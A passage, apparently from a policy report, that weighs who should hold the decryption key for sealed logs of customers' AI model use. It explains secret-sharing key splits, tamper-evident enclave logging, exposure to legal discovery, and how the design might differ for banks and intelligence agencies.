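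Since neither law makes customers give developers their prompts, the contract has to determine who can open a sealed log.

| Who holds the key | Cost in privacy | Weakness for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Little beyond the risk of keeping records | A customer that approved the misuse can refuse to open the log |
| Developer | Its staff could read any record they obtained | The customer may refuse to use the model |
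| Independent auditor | Another organisation becomes a target for thieves and courts | The auditor may depend on the customer for other work |
| Regulator or inspector | The state can read private work | Officials apply the law, not the developer's policy |
| Any two of customer, developer and auditor | The other two can open the log without the customer | Two of them have to cooperate |

The last option relies on secret sharing, a standard way to split a key so that one part alone is useless. The key is a number s, and a random number a sets the slope of the line y = s + ax. The customer receives the value of y at x = 1, the developer at x = 2 and the auditor at x = 3. If s is 7 and a is 5, these values are 12, 17 and 22. Together, the customer and the auditor can work out that y rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step, so s is 12 − 5 = 7. Someone with only one value can't find s, because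 a line from any starting point could fit that value. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single value gives no hint of s.

This protects the log better than giving the whole key to one organisation. Suppose each of the three has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its share to a thief, and the thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least two shares is

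3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single key holder. Requiring all three shares would lower the risk to one in a million. But then any one of them could block an investigation, and the customer under suspicion would have both the power and a reason to do so.

Using a different key for each account and each day would limit the damage further. An inspector investigating account 4172 could open that account's records for one week without seeing anyone else's. The enclave could also log who opened which records and why, so the customer could check that the inspection stayed within its agreed scope.

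The software has to prevent the customer from keeping two logs and showing the inspector the clean one. Shiina and colleagues solve a similar problem by having the log's enclave create its own signing key and tying each copy of the model to that key. A reader can then check that the log on display is the one the model wrote to. Their system also commits each record before releasing the information it describes. A logged enclave could likewise withhold its answer to a prompt until it had stored the record.

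An enclave can't stop its owner from destroying the disk that holds the log. Shiina and colleagues note that the reader may be unable to tell deliberate deletion from an accidental crash. The contract could require the customer to keep a second encrypted copy with the auditor, who without the key would learn only how large the log was and when it grew. It could also treat the loss of both copies as a reason to stop renewing the model's permission to run.

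Holding a share of the key could also expose a developer to demands for its customers' logs in lawsuits brought by outsiders. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says neither company has addressed whether someone suing an AI company could obtain logs that its customers hold. In US civil cases, parties must produce documents in their "possession, custody, or control", and many courts include documents that a party has a legal right to obtain. A developer with a broad right to open its customers' logs might therefore have to use that right to obtain them for an outside litigant. If the contract let it seek access only after a specific allegation and with the auditor's agreement, it could more easily argue that it didn't control the logs.

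For a bank, splitting the key between the customer, the developer and an auditor seems a fair compromise, especially if the software deletes unopened records after a fixed period such as six months. An intelligence agency would almost certainly reject it, since two outsiders could read classified work without its consent. Italy's arrangement for Paragon's spyware is a more realistic model for an intelligence agency. The Italian agencies stored logs that they reportedly couldn't delete, and a parliamentary committee inspected them. An AI developer in Paragon's position would hold no share of the key, but it could ask that the inspector check the records against its acceptable-use policy as well as the law, and tell the developer only whether there had been a violation.
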